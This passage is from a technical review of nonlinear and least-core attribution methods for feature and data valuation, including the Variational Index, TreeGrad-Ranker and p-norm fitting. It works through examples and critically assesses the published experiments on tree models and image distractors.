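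Under this distribution, one player's participation can depend on another's. To give each player a separate score, Bian and colleagues look for the closest distribution in which all players take part independently. This is a standard technique in statistics, known as a mean-field approximation. It works as follows:

1. Give every player a probability qᵢ = 1/2 of taking part.
2. Set each player's score sᵢ to its expected marginal contribution when the others take part with their current probabilities.
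3. Replace each qᵢ with 1/(1 + exp(−sᵢ/T)), which is above 1/2 if the score is positive.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the scores settle.

The first pass gives the Banzhaf values. The table shows what happens in the running example with T = 5.

| Pass | Batch 1 | Batch 2 | Batch 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.75 | 3.25 | 2.25 |
| 2 | 3.06 | 3.06 | 2.17 |
| 3 | 3.10 | 3.13 | 2.23 |
| Limit | 3.08 | 3.14 | 2.23 |

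All the scores are positive, so the probabilities rise to between 0.6 and 0.66. Batch 1 is less useful when the other batches are likely to be present, and it drops to second place. The new order has an inclusion AUC of 19, compared with 22 for the Shapley order.

This result depends on the units of U. If an analyst writes the accuracies as fractions (0.09 instead of 9) and leaves T at 5, the probabilities stay close to 1/2 and batch 1 stays first. Bian and colleagues tried temperatures of 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 1 and chose one at which the procedure converged.

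Bian and colleagues prove that if all players start with the same probability, the scores satisfy the null player axiom, symmetry and marginalism (their weak version of Young's condition, described earlier) after any number of passes. The scores are also weighted averages of marginal contributions, with non-negative weights that add up to 1, so they satisfy the dummy axiom and single-game monotonicity too, although the paper lists neither.

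TreeGrad-Ranker, which Li and colleagues published in 2026, also starts with every probability at 1/2. It then moves the probabilities towards a set S with a high value of D(S), the measure introduced earlier, which is half the difference between U(S) and the utility of all the other players. At each step, the method calculates

gᵢ = ½ × (i's expected marginal contribution under q + the same under 1 − q)

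It adds a multiple of gᵢ to each qᵢ, sets any result below 0 to 0 and any above 1 to 1, and repeats. A player's final score is the average of its gᵢ over all steps.

The first step again gives the Banzhaf values. Li and colleagues used 100 steps and a multiple of 5. With these settings, all three probabilities in the running example reach 1 after the first step and stay there. From then on, each batch's gᵢ is the average of what it adds alone and what it adds to the other two. The final scores are 3.50, 3.00 and 2.00.

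Finding the set with the highest D is generally infeasible for large games, and this kind of search can stop at a set that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall. The method is practical for decision trees because calculating the expected marginal contributions of all features once takes time proportional to the number of leaves. Li and colleagues prove that the scores satisfy the dummy axiom, symmetry and single-game monotonicity.

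### Which monotonicity these methods keep

All four methods satisfy single-game monotonicity, meaning that none of them can give a negative score to a player that never lowers U. Descriptions of nonlinear attribution sometimes list monotonicity among the axioms it gives up, which is wrong for this kind of monotonicity.

The Variational Index and TreeGrad-Ranker never give a negative score to a player that never lowers U, because their weights are non-negative. The egalitarian least core doesn't either, but for a different reason. If such a player had a negative score, adding it to any coalition would increase the shortfall, so every coalition with the largest shortfall would include it. Raising its score slightly and lowering all the others by equal amounts would then reduce the largest shortfall, which contradicts the definition of the least core.

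A similar argument covers the p-norm methods when p is finite. A coalition's error is its utility minus its fitted utility. If each error counts as its size to the power p − 1, the positive and negative errors in the best fit balance, both among the coalitions that contain player i and among those that do not. If i never lowered U but had a negative score, every error would increase when i joined, so the two groups could not both balance.

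The methods violate strong monotonicity. Suppose U({1}) rises from 6 to 8 in the running example, and U({1,2}) rises from 7 to 9. Batch 2's marginal contributions stay at 3, 1, 6 and 3, so its score should not change. Its Shapley value remains 3.17, but its egalitarian least core score falls from 2.75 to 2.25, and its score for p = ∞ falls from 3.33 to 3.

TreeGrad-Ranker gives batch 2 the same score before and after this change but fails a different test. If every coalition with batch 1 is worth 10 points less, batch 1 becomes harmful and its probability goes to 0 instead of 1. Batch 2's score then rises from 3.00 to 3.50, although its marginal contributions have not changed. The Variational Index fails a similar test, described earlier.

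### The four-player example again

The four-player game from the previous section, where the Shapley order is the worst possible, is a natural test for rules that give up linearity.

| Rule | Scores of players 1, 2, 3 and 4 | Order | Inclusion AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley | 0.25, −3.25, −2.75, −1.25 | 1, 4, 3, 2 | −30 |
| Egalitarian least core | 6, −5, −6, −2 | 1, 4, 2, 3 | −20 |
| p = ∞ | 1.5, 4.5, 3.5, −2 | 2, 3, 1, 4 | −19 |
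| TreeGrad-Ranker | 15.36, −7.93, 6.45, −1.99 | 1, 3, 4, 2 | −4 |
| Banzhaf | 1.88, −0.63, 1.88, −0.63 | 1 and 3 tie, then 2 and 4 | −7 to −2 |
| Best order | – | 4, 2, 1, 3 | 0 |

All three nonlinear rules improve on the Shapley value. But the Banzhaf value, which is linear, does much better than the egalitarian least core and the p = ∞ method, and about as well as TreeGrad-Ranker. The egalitarian least core still starts with players 1 and 4, the worst possible pair.

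TreeGrad-Ranker's search ends at {1,3}, where D is 7. The highest value of D is 8.5, at {1,2,4}, the three players that the best order adds first. The search doesn't find this set because changing any one player's probability from its value at {1,3} would lower D.

This example shows that a rule can give up linearity and still rank players badly in the kind of game that Li and colleagues use to argue against the axiom. A single artificial game is weak evidence of typical performance, however.

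### Tests of the Variational Index

Bian and colleagues tested their method on data and features. They limited the main experiments to about 25 players or fewer so that they could calculate all the values exactly.

The data valuation experiments used synthetic data, a breast cancer dataset with 569 examples and 1,797 images of handwritten digits. Each player was a group of training examples, formed either at random or by similarity. The groups were removed in order of their scores to measure how fast test accuracy fell. The Variational Index caused the fastest fall in some settings. In others, it did about as well as the Banzhaf value, or the curves for all three rules were hard to tell apart.

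To test feature attribution, they trained boosted trees, logistic regression and a small neural network to classify income from twelve census features. Removing features in the order given by the Variational Index usually made the predicted probability fall fastest, but again some cases showed no clear difference.

The Variational Index always had the lowest "decoupling error", the distance between the independent distribution and the original one. This is weak evidence that its scores are better, because the method is designed to minimise that error. The same applies to a test on artificial games with six to ten players, where the Variational Index came closer than the Shapley and Banzhaf values to each player's true probability of taking part.

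The convergence figures help explain why the rankings often resemble those of the Banzhaf value. The procedure settled within 5 to 10 passes, with most of the change in the first. In the six experiments for which Bian and colleagues give figures, the first pass typically moved the probabilities by 0.02 to 0.10, and the second by at most about 0.005. Changes this small are unlikely to reorder players unless their scores are already close.

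Each pass needs about as much computation as the Banzhaf value. To reduce the computation, Bian and colleagues suggest evaluating U on one random sample of coalitions and reusing the results with new weights in every pass, though this can make the estimates noisier.

### Tests on tree models

The two 2026 papers by Li and colleagues test feature rankings for tree models. *TreeGrad-Ranker* trains a decision tree on each of nine datasets (six classification, three regression) and explains 200 test inputs from each. It measures the average prediction as features are added from the highest score to the lowest (insertion, where higher is better) and from the lowest to the highest (deletion, where lower is better). Insertion is the inclusion AUC divided by the number of features.

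The baselines were the Banzhaf value, nine Beta Shapley values including the Shapley value, and a greedy search that picks one feature at a time. Li and colleagues gave Beta Shapley an advantage by choosing the best of its nine versions separately for every input and measure. TreeGrad-Ranker still did significantly better on insertion. In the results section, they call it "competitive" on deletion, but in the abstract and conclusion they claim an improvement on both measures. They report the results as curves without a table of averages, so the size of the improvement is hard to judge.

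Numerical errors in the baselines are unlikely to explain the result of the comparison. Linear TreeShap, a popular fast algorithm for computing the Shapley values of trees, becomes very inaccurate for deep trees, but Li and colleagues used a new algorithm with errors up to 10¹⁵ times smaller.

TreeGrad-Ranker takes more computation than the Banzhaf or Shapley value. The Banzhaf value requires one calculation of the expected marginal contributions, and the Shapley value requires about ten for a tree of depth 20. TreeGrad-Ranker requires two per step, or 200 for 100 steps. A variant with a more sophisticated update rule came close to its final performance after ten steps, or about 20 calculations.

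In their paper on nonlinear attribution, Li and colleagues tested five p-norm methods and the egalitarian least core on twelve datasets. They trained a model of five boosted trees on each dataset and averaged the inclusion AUC over 100 inputs. The last column of the table gives the best result from ten Beta Shapley values, which again include the Shapley value.

| Dataset | Features | Best nonlinear method | p = 5 | Banzhaf | Best Beta Shapley |
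|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gesture phases | 32 | 10.82 (p = 10) | 10.77 | 10.32 | 10.28 |
| Theorem proving | 51 | 33.68 (p = 10) | 33.50 | 31.52 | 30.56 |
| Wave energy | 48 | 18.09 (p = 5) | 18.09 | 17.77 | 17.65 |
| Jannis | 54 | 27.27 (p = 5) | 27.27 | 24.53 | 24.21 |
| Spambase | 57 | 26.74 (p = 5) | 26.74 | 26.67 | 26.83 |
| Superconductors | 81 | 31.95 (least core) | 31.67 | 31.58 | 31.64 |
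| Letter | 16 | 2.59 (p = 10) | 2.48 | 1.85 | 1.44 |
| Pendigits | 16 | 4.84 (p = 5) | 4.84 | 4.78 | 4.52 |
| EEG eye state | 14 | 4.40 (p = 5) | 4.40 | 4.35 | 4.44 |
| Wine quality | 11 | 2.89 (p = 5) | 2.89 | 2.84 | 2.68 |
| Elevators | 18 | 8.15 (least core) | 8.04 | 8.01 | 8.12 |
| Credit | 10 | 3.38 (p = 2.5) | 3.29 | 3.37 | 3.36 |

A nonlinear method has the highest average on ten of the twelve datasets, and Beta Shapley has the highest on the other two. On those ten, the best nonlinear method beats the best linear method by 40% on Letter, 11% on Jannis, 7% on theorem proving, 5% on gesture phases and less than 2% on the other six. The egalitarian least core, which satisfies efficiency, has the highest average on two of the ten, so these results do not support dropping both efficiency and linearity in every case.

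Picking the best of six methods after seeing the results exaggerates what an analyst could achieve. Fixing p = 5 in advance makes the comparison fairer. The method with p = 5 beats the best linear method on eight datasets and the Banzhaf value on eleven.

The comparison with the Banzhaf value is especially informative because the two methods differ only in the exponent. Nonlinearity alone does not seem to explain the improvement, since the method with p = 1.5 is also nonlinear but beats the Banzhaf value only on Elevators. The method with p = ∞ beats it on four datasets. The improvement seems to come from giving large errors more weight than least squares does, without letting a few coalitions determine the whole fit.

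Li and colleagues conclude that no method is best on every dataset. Their case against linearity also depends on the inclusion AUC, the only measure used in these tests. They discuss data valuation as a motivation, but the players in all twelve experiments are features of tree models, so the tests don't show whether the nonlinear scores would find mislabelled examples or choose better training sets. Neither paper compares TreeGrad-Ranker with the p-norm methods.

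For tree models, the p-norm methods are also harder to compute than semivalues, which have fast exact algorithms. The p-norm methods require computing U for every coalition, which is 262,144 values for the 18 features of Elevators. For the six datasets with more than 30 features, Li and colleagues instead drew 1,000 random coalitions per feature. The nonlinear methods still outperformed the linear ones on five of these six datasets, even though only the nonlinear methods had sampling error.

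Uniform sampling also produces mostly medium-sized coalitions. With the 54 features of Jannis, about 95% of random coalitions contain between 20 and 34 features, whereas the inclusion AUC uses one coalition of each size. An approximation based on this sample may therefore describe the first few steps of the ranking poorly.

### Distractors in images

*Seeing Through Distractions* (Nagarajan, Yamauchi and Kera, October 2026) argues for the least core without relying on the inclusion AUC. It examines "contextual distractors", parts of an image that lower the model's score for a class when added to the rest of the image, even if the predicted label stays the same. A contextual distractor may still raise the score when little else is visible.

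Let D be the distractor, C the rest of the image, and rⱼ the average amount that D adds to j of the m parts of C. Nagarajan and colleagues assume that rⱼ never rises as j increases. They then compare two quantities:

- A semivalue that treats D as one player gives it a weighted average of r₀, r₁, …, rₘ.
- The least core gives D at most rₘ + e, where e is the largest shortfall. C must receive at least U(C) − e, and efficiency leaves only the remainder for D.

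If the contributions to small contexts are large enough, the average exceeds the least core's upper limit. This also happens with batch 1 in the running example, which never lowers accuracy and so is not a distractor. It adds 6 points alone, 4 on average to one other batch, and 1 to both. Its least core value is at most 1 + 2.5 = 3.5, while its Shapley value is 3.67.

This argument depends on efficiency, so it does not extend to the p-norm methods. It also does not show that linearity in particular causes the problem. Leave-one-out is linear and gives D a score of exactly rₘ, which is always negative for a distractor, while the least core's limit may be positive. Nagarajan and colleagues prove that a semivalue's score for D falls relative to the least core's as more weight goes to large contexts. They do not recommend putting all the weight on large contexts, because the scores would then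 miss any real support that D gives in smaller ones.

In their first experiment, they trained a neural network to distinguish dogs, cats and birds. They added a red marker to every dog image and to 30% of the cat images, so the network could learn to associate the marker with dogs. They divided each of 100 cat images into 64 patches and scored the patches. The marker raised the network's cat score when little of the cat was visible and lowered it when much of the cat was visible. For most images, the marked patches had a higher total Shapley value than total least-core score.

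The second experiment used ordinary photographs, with 354 distractors for one network and 108 for another. In one photograph of a stove, adding the fire to a partial view lowered the stove score from 9.00 to 7.80, yet the Shapley value gave the fire 3.60 and the egalitarian least core gave it 0.85. In a photograph of a flagpole, adding the flag lowered the score from 9.87 to 7.05, yet the Shapley value gave the flag 3.76 and the least core gave it 1.77. The least core gave both distractors less credit than the Shapley value did, but the credit was still positive.

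These photographs are limited evidence about images in general, because Nagarajan and colleagues kept a region only if it helped on average in weak contexts and harmed in strong ones. In their theorem, this pattern favours the least core. They also added up the scores of separate patches, while the theorem treats the distractor as one player. The sum of the patches' Shapley values can differ from the Shapley value of the distractor as a single player.

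Sampling creates a larger gap between the theorem and the experiments. The least core has a condition for every coalition, and 64 patches form about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ coalitions, so Nagarajan and colleagues sampled 6,400 at random for each cat image. The theorem relies on the condition for one coalition, the image without the marker, which a sample has about a 1 in 3 × 10¹⁵ chance of including. The guarantee therefore does not cover the scores they calculated.

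Omitting a single coalition can change the result considerably. In the running example, dropping the condition for {2,3} changes the least core from 3.5, 2.75 and 2.75 to 5.33, 2.33 and 1.33. Batch 1 gains and the other two lose, because {2,3} is the only coalition that shows how well they do together without batch 1.

Nagarajan and colleagues cite their companion paper, which found the same kind of problem in games with distractors. Sampling made harmful features harder to identify, while useful ones remained easy to find. That paper also found that the choice among least-core scores matters in practice, and it proposes a selection rule that approaches the nucleolus. An exact solution can be computed in reasonable time if a fast procedure can find a coalition that violates the current conditions, but such procedures are hard to obtain for image classifiers.
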